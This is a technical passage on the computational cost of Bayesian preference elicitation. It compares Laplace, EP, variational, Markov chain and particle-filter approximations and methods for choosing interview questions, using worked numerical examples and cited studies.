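Each Newton step solves a set of linear equations, and the work grows with the cube of the number of utilities. For 66 utilities, that is about 300,000 operations. Bonilla and colleagues refitted the Gaussian after every answer, but to keep the interview fast, they did not update the similarity settings they had learned from earlier people.

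A variational approximation instead searches for the Gaussian q that is closest to the whole posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. This is the same as maximising

E_q[log Pr(answers | u)] − KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards a good fit to the answers, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The normalising constant appears in neither term. The computer maximises the expression numerically, which usually takes longer than a Laplace fit. The method penalises q heavily for covering regions where the posterior has little probability, so it tends to make q too narrow. In this form, it also can't handle error-free answers, because every Gaussian gives some probability to excluded values, which makes the divergence infinite.

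The next table compares the approximations after a single yes at l = 0.6, with a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a probit error of 0.1. If the person could instead have an 80% chance of the best outcome, every method would recommend that gamble. The last column gives the expected loss from that recommendation.

| Method | Mean of u(s) | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
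|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.697 | 0.130 | 0.018 |
| Moment matching or EP | 0.697 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Variational | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| Laplace | 0.668 | 0.118 | 0.008 |

The exact posterior has a longer tail on the high side, where outcome s would be better than the gamble. All the Gaussian approximations understate that tail, even the one with the right mean and variance. Laplace also underestimates the mean, because it is centered on the posterior's peak, which is lower than the mean when the longer tail is on the high side. With a tolerance of 0.01, an analyst using Laplace would stop here, but one using the exact posterior would ask another question.

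The skew can be much stronger with more answers. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 0.44 in this example. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) found skewness of up to 1.3 in absolute value after about ten comparisons between points on a curve.

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) compares Laplace and EP with the exact posterior. In one example, the data were numerical values on one part of a curve and 30 comparisons on the other. All three methods gave similar results where the data were numerical. Where there were only comparisons, Laplace heavily underestimated the mean and the range of plausible values, and EP used a large variance to cover the skewed posterior. Neither approximation gave reliable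 95% intervals.

*Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) shows a similar pattern for yes-or-no data, where EP usually covers the posterior better than Laplace because it is designed to match the mean and variance. Benavoli and colleagues also cite an extensive 2008 comparison in which Nickisch and Rasmussen favoured EP for its accuracy, unless the user couldn't accept a slightly longer running time than Laplace's.

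*DT-PBO* (2025), which compares a tree-based model of preferences with Gaussian processes, still uses Laplace. It describes the exact skewed posterior as computationally intractable and leaves other approximations to future research. Wu and Gardner (2026) use a variational Gaussian process in their experiments, which have up to 128 comparisons. They limit the computation by summarising the utility function with at most 200 points. Neither paper measures how far its approximation is from the exact posterior, so the 2020 comparisons remain the more direct evidence on accuracy.

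The Laplace approximation doesn't work for some kinds of answer. When people can pick several laptops from a list, Benavoli and colleagues assume that each person has several utility functions, such as one for speed and one for weight. Swapping the two functions leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the posterior has several equivalent peaks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rejected Laplace and fitted a variational Gaussian.

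### Data augmentation and Markov chains

Sampling methods avoid choosing a shape for the posterior. One of them, data augmentation, uses the fact that the update would be easy if people stated numbers instead of answering yes or no. Under the probit model, a person who says yes at 0.6 has formed a noisy impression of u(s) above 0.6. The analyst doesn't know the impression but can draw plausible values for it.

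Suppose a draw gives an impression of 0.70. With a prior mean of 0.5, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 0.1, the impression gets a weight of 0.8. Given this impression, u(s) has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66 and standard deviation 0.089. The analyst draws a value of u(s) from this Gaussian, uses it to draw a new impression above 0.6, and repeats the cycle. With several answers, each cycle draws one impression per answer and then all the utilities together. In the long run, the draws of u(s) follow the exact posterior, including its skew.

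Bourdache and colleagues use a version of this for the weights a person puts on different criteria. After each answer, they average the Gaussians from many drawn impressions and treat the average as a Gaussian. An average of Gaussian densities with different means isn't itself Gaussian, so this step brings back an error much like the one in moment matching.

They then draw a fresh sample of 100 sets of weights and group them into 20 clusters, because using more clusters took longer without noticeably improving the recommendations. With only 100 draws, a region with a posterior probability of 1% has a 37% chance of containing none of them, so the estimate of expected loss can miss unlikely but serious mistakes.

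This was still good enough in their simulations. One problem was to choose the best selection from 100 items within a weight limit. Selections were judged on five criteria, but the simulated person cared about only one. With 24% of answers wrong, the final selection reached at least 96% of the best possible value on average, after no more than 15 questions. A method that treated every answer as certain never got above 94%, and in three quarters of the problems it reached at most 90%. The gain came from allowing for mistakes, which even a rough posterior can do. The computer needed about four seconds between questions in this problem and one to two seconds in a simpler one. Much of that time probably went into finding the best selection and the next question, since both required solving large optimisation problems.

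Data augmentation in its full form is a Markov chain method, meaning that each draw depends on the one before. A more general kind works with any prior and response model:

1. Start from some utility function u.
2. Propose a small random change to it, giving v.
3. Calculate the ratio of posterior densities, P(v | answers) / P(u | answers).
4. Move to v if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
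5. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early draws.

The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, so the analyst never has to compute the difficult integral. However, successive draws are correlated. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and falls geometrically with distance, 10,000 draws estimate a mean only about as precisely as 530 independent ones. A chain can also stay near one peak of the posterior and miss another, for example when the answers fit two types of people. Analysts check for this by starting several chains from different points and comparing them.

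For probit answers, faster samplers use the known form of the exact posterior, in which the difficult part is a truncated Gaussian with one dimension per answer. Drawing from the full Gaussian and rejecting the draws that contradict an answer becomes impractical, because the share of draws kept shrinks exponentially as answers accumulate. Benavoli and colleagues use linear elliptical slice sampling, which draws an ellipse through the current point, calculates which parts satisfy every constraint and picks the next point from those parts, so it never rejects a draw.

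They timed five methods on artificial yes-or-no data with 1,000 to 4,500 observations, taking 3,100 draws with each sampler:

- Laplace was the fastest, but Benavoli and colleagues describe its poor accuracy as well known.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose Markov chain method, was the slowest.
- Linear elliptical slice sampling was faster than both EP and ordinary elliptical slice sampling above about 2,200 observations.
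- Ordinary elliptical slice sampling also failed a standard convergence check above 2,500 observations, so it would have needed even more time.

An interview has perhaps 20 answers, so the crossover at 2,200 hardly matters for one person, though it matters more for a model that pools many people's answers. In short interviews, an analyst no longer has to accept Laplace's errors to save time. In the experiments on preferential optimisation, which used up to 110 comparisons, sampling from the exact posterior gave better results than Laplace on all six test problems and took less computing time. Benavoli and Azzimonti likewise report that sampling is more accurate than Laplace, EP or variational Gaussians for preferences.

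### Particle filters

A particle filter updates its existing sample after each answer, whereas a Markov chain normally has to run again. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 utility functions (the particles) from the prior and gives them equal weight. After each answer, the analyst multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that answer under its utilities. This takes one multiplication per particle plus the work of computing the probabilities, so it is among the least computationally demanding updates available.

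The particles run out as answers accumulate. If answers contain no errors and each one rules out half the particles, 1,000 particles fall to about one after ten answers (1,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). The particles run out fastest when the questions are informative, because a question that splits the distribution evenly also removes the most particles.

Allowing for mistakes slows the decline but does not stop it. No particle disappears, but a few end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a particle's weight. After ten answers that each divide the particles evenly and independently, 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 2 with a 3% error rate and about 10 with a 12% error rate.

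Starting with more particles helps only briefly. To have 1,000 left after ten error-free answers, the analyst needs about a million at the start, and after twenty answers about a billion. Analysts therefore combine other remedies:

- **Resampling.** When the effective sample size falls too low, the analyst draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. This removes useless particles but creates many identical copies.
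- **Moving.** The analyst then runs a few Markov chain steps on each copy, using all the answers so far. The copies spread out again without changing the distribution that they represent. This is the most reliable remedy and also the most expensive.
- **Adding noise.** A cheaper way to separate the copies is to shift each one at random. On its own this widens the posterior, so the analyst also pulls every particle slightly towards the mean. If each particle keeps 98% of its distance from the mean, noise with about 20% of the posterior standard deviation restores the original spread.
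- **Starting again.** The analyst can draw a completely new sample after each answer, as Bourdache and colleagues do.

Adding noise preserves the mean and variance but blurs the distribution's other features, much like refitting a Gaussian. It can put particles in the gap between clusters representing two types of people, or back in regions that error-free answers had excluded. If no particle lies near the person's true utilities, resampling can't create one because it only copies existing particles, and even the Markov chain steps may take a long time to reach those utilities.

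### When an error becomes the next prior

Particle filters, pruned mixtures and one-pass Gaussian updates usually keep only the current approximation. Any error in it then becomes part of the prior for the next update and can mislead the analyst in the same ways as a misspecified prior.

EP, Laplace, variational methods and full Markov chains can avoid this accumulation by going back to the original prior and all the answers each time. Their errors can still affect which questions are asked, and so what the analyst learns. Benavoli and colleagues showed this in the experiment with points on a curve. They started from seven comparisons, gave Laplace and the exact method the same prior, and let Laplace choose the actual questions for four rounds. In the first round, the two methods would have asked almost the same question. From the second round on, the exact method would have asked about a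 point very close to the curve's peak, while Laplace explored the edge of the range.

They then repeated the experiment 20 times, letting each method choose its own questions for 100 rounds. The exact method did better under every rule for choosing questions, although the gap was smaller for a partly random rule. The methods used the same fixed prior settings, so the advantage came from the posterior alone. The comparisons were between points on a known curve, not gambles, but the prior and response model were of the same kind.

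An analyst can limit approximation errors by storing the original prior and every answer. A fast approximation can then choose the questions during the interview, and a slower sampler can recalculate the posterior from the stored prior and answers before the analyst stops or makes a recommendation. This is close to what Chajewska and colleagues did in 2000, and with only a few dozen answers the extra calculation is usually practical. Recalculating corrects only computational errors, not errors in the original prior or the response model.

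## What does choosing each question cost?

Choosing a question usually takes far more computation than updating on its answer, because the analyst has to try out every possible answer to every candidate question. Shortcuts make this manageable if the analyst chooses each question as if it were the last. Planning several questions ahead takes much more computation. The analyst can do this computation before the interview, but that usually means choosing the questions for one particular prior.

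### Trying out every answer

To find a question's EVOI, the analyst updates the distribution as if the person had said yes and finds the best decision, then repeats both steps for no. With 66 outcomes and a threshold at every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, there are 6,534 possible standard gamble questions, so evaluating them all requires 13,068 trial updates. At 18 milliseconds per update, the speed of Guo and Sanner's method, choosing one question would take nearly four minutes. If each update needed a one-second run of a Markov chain, the choice would take 3.6 hours.

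The analyst can avoid most of those runs by drawing one sample from the current posterior and reweighting it for each trial answer. With 10,000 utility functions in the sample, computing the mean utilities for all 13,068 trial answers takes about 9 billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

Questions with more possible answers take more computation to evaluate. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, Imai and Camerer (2016) asked people to divide money between an earlier and a later date. If people divide 100 tokens, there are 101 possible answers, and each requires a separate Bayesian update.

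Asking people to compare gambles also increases the number of possible questions. The payoffs and probabilities that Toubia and colleagues considered could form up to 175 gambles, which would give up to 15,225 pairs. They used only a subset, and left out pairs in which one gamble was plainly better.

### Thresholds where two decisions tie

A threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a few need checking. The two-treatment example shows why. Treatment B is worth 0.6, and the best threshold was also 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, a patient whose u(s) is 0.55 says yes, and the analyst recommends A although B would be better. Under the uniform prior, such mistakes lower expected utility by 0.005, which is the difference between the EVOI of 0.075 at 0.5 and 0.08 at 0.6. With a threshold above 0.6, the analyst recommends B to some patients for whom A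 would be better.

The same reasoning works with more decisions. If utilities are independent, and the other utilities are held at their means, the expected utility of each decision is a straight line when plotted against u(s). Suppose the analyst would recommend one decision after a yes and another after a no. Moving the threshold towards the point where those two decisions' lines cross changes the recommendation only for people who gain from the change, so the best threshold is always at a crossing.

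Chajewska and colleagues assumed error-free answers, but the argument also holds for a fixed error rate e below 50%. Such errors multiply the benefit of moving the threshold by 1 − 2e and do not move the crossing. Under the logit model, however, the best threshold can lie slightly to one side of the crossing.

Some crossings can also be skipped. As the threshold rises, the mean of u(s) rises after both a yes and a no, so once a decision stops being the best after a given answer, it can't become the best again. If n decisions are each best for some value of u(s), at most 2n − 1 thresholds remain to be checked. Ten decisions form 45 pairs but leave at most 19 thresholds.

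### Counting strategies

In prenatal testing, the number of possible strategies is a problem. A woman chooses a test, sees the result and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. A strategy specifies in advance what to do after every possible result. A test with 20 possible results and two options after each allows 2²⁰ strategies, or about a million.

Chajewska and colleagues proved that the number of strategies that are best for some value of u(s) is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, the diagram of all choices and chance events. If each option in this example has a guaranteed outcome, the tree has one node for the test result, 20 for the choices and 40 for the outcomes. So at most 61 of the million strategies can be best for some value of u(s), and there are at most 121 thresholds to check for each outcome.

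The proof works backwards from the outcomes, where each node has a single line. At a choice, the analyst takes whichever line is highest, and no straight line can be highest over two separate ranges. At a chance event, the analyst averages the branches, and the average bends only where one of the branches bends. Neither step produces more line segments than the branches had in total.

### A formula for the best threshold

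The car-rental problem has no sequence of choices, but it has about 62 billion possible cars. A question about one parameter, v, affects only some of the cars, so Braziunas and Boutilier avoided going through all of them after each trial answer.

Let m be the expected utility of the best unaffected car, and suppose that an affected car has an expected utility of a·v + b. With a mixture of uniform distributions as the prior, the expected utility after the answer is a piecewise quadratic function of the threshold. Its maximum is at

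l* = (m − b) / a

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. For example, if m is 0.6 and the affected car is worth 0.5v + 0.2, the best threshold is 0.8. At that value of v the two cars are equally good, so the formula gives another tie point.

The analyst still has to find m and the best affected cars. Because a car's utility is a sum of 13 smaller functions, a computer can optimise over a few attributes at a time without listing whole cars. In 2005, the calculation took about one second per question, fast enough for a live interview. It assumed that the answers contained no errors and that the parameters had independent priors.

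### Asking about the options themselves

Treatment B gives the best outcome with probability 0.6, so a standard gamble question at l = 0.6 is the same as the patient's choice between A and B. This is the most useful question in that example.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved a more general result for questions in which a person picks a favourite from k options. A website might show the k options as a shortlist, which is valuable if it contains something good for each plausible kind of customer, or as a question, which is valuable if the answer improves a later recommendation. If answers are error-free, the best shortlist of k options is also the best question with k options.

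The proof starts with any question of this kind:

1. For each possible answer, find the decision that the analyst would then recommend.
2. Put those decisions together in a new shortlist.
3. Let the person choose from it. They know their own utilities, so they do at least as well as they would by following the analyst's recommendation.

So for every question, some shortlist is worth at least as much. Any shortlist is also worth at least as much when used as a question, because the analyst can always recommend whatever the person picked. The highest value of any question therefore equals the highest value of any shortlist.

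This saves computation because a shortlist's value depends only on the options in it. One database in Viappiani and Boutilier's 2020 paper has 187 rental homes, which form 17,391 pairs. Scoring every pair as a question takes about 6.5 million expected-utility calculations, because the analyst has to evaluate all 187 homes after each of the two possible answers. Scoring every pair as a shortlist takes about 35,000.

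A greedy method is faster still. It starts with the best single option, then adds whichever one improves the shortlist most. For a pair of homes, it scores 187 single homes and then 186 pairs.

An example with four laptops shows how the greedy method can miss the best pair. Half the customers care only about battery life and half only about speed.

| Laptop | Utility if only battery life matters | Utility if only speed matters | Average |
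|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest averages, but together they are worth only 0.6. The greedy method picks one of them first, then adds the extreme laptop that complements it, and reaches 0.8. The best pair, laptops 1 and 4, is worth 1.

Query iteration, another method that Viappiani and Boutilier propose, repeatedly applies the replacement step from the proof. Suppose it starts with laptops 2 and 3. A customer who picks laptop 2 must care about speed, so laptop 1 replaces it, and a customer who picks laptop 3 must care about battery life, so laptop 4 replaces it. The method finds the best pair in one step here, but in other problems it can stop at a worse set.

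The greedy method guarantees at least 75% of the best pair's value, and at least 63% for larger sets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) relies on the same kind of guarantee. In elicitation, however, even a question with an EVOI of zero can satisfy the guarantee. In the example of the two treatments, the best pair is worth 0.68, and 75% of that is 0.51, which is less than the 0.6 the analyst can get without asking anything.

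Response errors weaken the link between shortlists and questions. The link still holds under a constant error rate if the analyst also considers smaller sets. Under the logit model, asking about the best pair to recommend can be worth less than asking the best question, by up to about 0.28/μ. That maximum is 0.028 when μ = 10, about a third of the EVOI in the treatment example, and 0.093 when μ = 3, which is more than the EVOI.

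Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on products, not gambles. In a version that uses minimax regret instead of a prior, they report that finding the best pair among 506 houses took 277 seconds by exact optimisation and 2.8 seconds by query iteration. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes Viappiani and Boutilier's 2010 Bayesian algorithm as considering only a small number of questions, and develops a gradient-based alternative.

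In a medical decision, asking about the strategies directly can be too demanding, because each may lead to dozens of outcomes. A standard gamble question about one outcome is easier, even if its EVOI is lower. Chajewska and colleagues suggest including the effort of answering in each question's score. The penalty would be higher for a question near the person's point of indifference and lower for a second consecutive question about the same outcome.

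### Choosing questions by information

Another way to save computation is to ignore the decision and choose the question that reveals most about the person's utilities, as DOSE does. Toubia and colleagues also chose their questions about gambles in this way:

1. After each answer, find the most probable values of the three parameters.
2. For each candidate pair of gambles, calculate how sharply the posterior would curve around those values after either choice.
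3. Ask about the pair with the highest expected curvature, as measured by the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix.

Sharper curvature at the peak means a narrower posterior. With a single parameter, quadrupling the curvature roughly halves the standard deviation. The method is fast because it needs no integral, but like the Laplace approximation, it relies only on the posterior's shape at its peak.

Imai and Camerer used a list of candidate utility functions and chose the question with the highest value of

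Σ Pr(r) · Σ P(u | r)²

where the outer sum runs over the answers and the inner sum over the candidates. The inner sum is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior give the same candidate, so it approaches 1 as the analyst becomes certain. They had also tried a criterion based on the KL divergence, but it took significantly longer to prepare each question.

If 100 candidates are equally likely and answers contain no errors, the faster score is the same for a question that splits them 50–50 as for one that splits them 99–1. With a 3% error rate, the score is higher for the even split.

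The example of the two treatments showed that the most informative question isn't always the most useful one. The table adds the amount of information in each answer, assuming a uniform prior and no errors.

| Threshold | Information from the answer | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.080 |

The loss from using 0.5 instead of 0.6 is small, but the problem grows with the number of outcomes. When answers are error-free, a question at the median of any outcome's utility provides exactly one bit of information. With 66 outcomes, the analyst has 66 equally informative questions, most of which may be irrelevant to the decision. A fixed error rate reduces the information from each question by the same amount, so it doesn't help the analyst choose among them.

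### When one answer isn't enough

EVOI does take the decision into account, but it can be zero for every question even when a series of questions would help. Boutilier's seven-outcome problem shows how this happens.

The safe decision leads to outcome 7, whose utility is between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.75. Each of the six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes on the circle, with equal probability. The two outcomes in the person's favourite pair each have a utility between 0.9 and 1, and the other four each have a utility between 0 and 0.1.

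Each risky outcome has a one-in-three chance of being in the favoured pair, so its mean utility is 0.95/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35. Every risky decision therefore has an expected utility of 0.35, and the analyst recommends the safe one.

If the person says, without error, that u₁ is above 0.9, the mean of u₂ rises to 0.5. The risky decision that leads to outcome 1 or 2 is then worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, still less than 0.75. A "no" wouldn't raise the value of any risky decision above 0.75 either, so the question has an EVOI of zero. By symmetry, the questions about the other risky outcomes also have an EVOI of zero.

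A second question, about outcome 2, identifies the favourites. They are 1 and 2 if the answer is yes, and 6 and 1 if it is no. Either way, the analyst can recommend a risky decision worth 0.95.

If the first answer is no, the analyst may need three questions in total. The best plan with at most two questions yields 0.85 on average. If the analyst can ask a third when necessary, the best plan always yields 0.95 and takes 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the total penalty averages about 0.05, and the questions improve the decision by 0.20.

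The analyst would notice the problem from the expected utility loss. It is 0.20 at the start, so under the stopping rule the analyst should continue, but EVOI doesn't rank any question above the others. The analyst could instead measure how much information each question provides about which decision is best. A question about outcome 1 provides 0.92 bits, and a question about the safe outcome provides none.

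The same thing can happen in larger problems. When EVOI reached zero in the car-rental test, it meant only that no single further answer would change the recommended car.

Looking ahead directly takes a lot of computation. If one step requires 13,068 trial updates, two steps require about 170 million, because each trial answer leads to another full set of questions. At 18 milliseconds per update, that takes more than a month. The tie-point result doesn't shorten this search, because Chajewska and colleagues proved it for a question followed immediately by a decision. Imai and Camerer, who also chose questions myopically, note that finding the best sequence of tests is NP-hard and difficult even to approximate.

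### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier formulated the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when something relevant is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's utility function, which never changes. The analyst can ask a question, which carries a small penalty and may get a mistaken answer, or make a recommendation, which ends the interview.

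If c(q) is the penalty for question q and δ is a discount factor, the value of having distribution P is

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + δ · Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r) ] }

The first part is the value of recommending now, and the second is the value of asking a question and then continuing as well as possible. V appears on both sides, so a question's value includes the value of the later questions it makes worthwhile.

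No simple formula gives V for all possible distributions. Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function of the threshold and of the upper and lower limits of a uniform distribution. A computer adjusted these functions by repeatedly choosing a random distribution and question, calculating the right-hand side of the equation, and moving the approximation towards it.

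The times below are for a 933 MHz PC in 2002. They exclude a quicker first round of training, and the last two totals are calculated from the reported time per step.

| Problem | Training steps | Time per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 outcomes | 160,000 | 0.074 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| 7 outcomes | 160,000 | 0.173 seconds | 7.7 hours |
| 20 outcomes | 240,000 | 0.57 seconds | 38 hours |

After training, choosing a question took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation also covered any prior made of uniform distributions, so the analyst could change the prior without retraining it.

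Boutilier called the results preliminary. The procedure often got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions, and it sometimes continued after the answers had settled the decision. Boutilier attributed these faults to the loose approximation.

The treatment of mixtures may be another cause. Boutilier valued a question under a mixture by averaging its values under the separate pieces. This overstates the question's value, because it assumes the analyst will know which piece is right when making the recommendation. In the seven-outcome problem, two types remain after the first yes. Under either type alone, a risky decision is worth 0.95, so every question gets a value of 0.95 minus its cost. A useless question about the safe outcome therefore scores as high as one that would reveal the person's type.

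### Tables of questions

Toubia and colleagues also moved the computation to before the interview, but they kept the myopic rule. Since each question has two possible answers, they could work out every sequence of answers in advance and store the next question for each, so the computer only had to look it up during the interview. Ten questions need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. Their 16 questions about gambles needed 65,535, and their 20 questions about delayed payments needed 1,048,575.

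The table grows quickly if people can give more than two answers. Allowing "indifferent" as a third answer raises the number of entries for ten questions from 1,023 to 29,524. If people can state any number, a complete table is impossible.

Most entries in such a table go unused. The 125 people in the adaptive group together answered 2,000 questions about gambles, so they used at most 3% of the 65,535 entries. Toubia and colleagues say their method is fast enough to choose questions during the interview without a noticeable delay, so the table mainly made the survey easier to run.

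A slower method could run while people think. Participants took about ten seconds per gamble question. While they consider one question, the computer can prepare the next one for each possible answer, then discard the one it doesn't use.

A table is valid for only one prior. Toubia and colleagues fixed their prior before collecting any data, because updating the population's mean and covariance between participants would have caused long delays. An analyst who wants a different prior for each combination of five age groups and two genders needs ten tables.

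In Imai and Camerer's study, the computer calculated and stored the probability of every answer to every question under each candidate utility function while participants read the instructions. These probabilities don't depend on the prior, so the analyst can reuse them after changing the candidates' prior probabilities, and has to calculate more only when adding a candidate or question. The computer still has to score the questions during the interview.

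### Networks trained on simulated people

A neural network can replace the table when there are too many paths to list. Deep Adaptive Design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network on simulated interviews. In each interview, the computer draws a person's parameters from the prior, the network chooses the questions, and the response model generates the answers. Training adjusts the network to choose questions whose answers, taken together, better distinguish the true parameters from others drawn from the same prior.

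Training the network can be slow, but it then selects each question in milliseconds. It also isn't myopic, because it is trained to maximize the information from the whole interview. Foster and colleagues tested it on problems that included choices between immediate and delayed payments but no gambles.

Daolang Huang and colleagues published a version in 2024 that trains the network to improve a final decision instead of maximising information. This is closer to what an adviser needs, but they did not test it on gambles either. PABBO, a 2025 system that learns from comparisons between pairs of options, was also not tested on gambles. The evidence that precomputed questions work for gambles therefore comes from the simpler tables.

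Networks depend on the prior much as tables do. If every simulated person has a risk parameter ρ between 0.2 and 1.7, the network isn't trained to choose questions for someone with a ρ of 2.5. An analyst can train on a wider range of people, but the questions may then suit typical people less well.

Answers to the old questions are still useful under a new prior. The analyst can recalculate the posterior from the stored answers, without retraining the network or rebuilding the table, and choose a few more questions during the interview if the expected loss is still too high.
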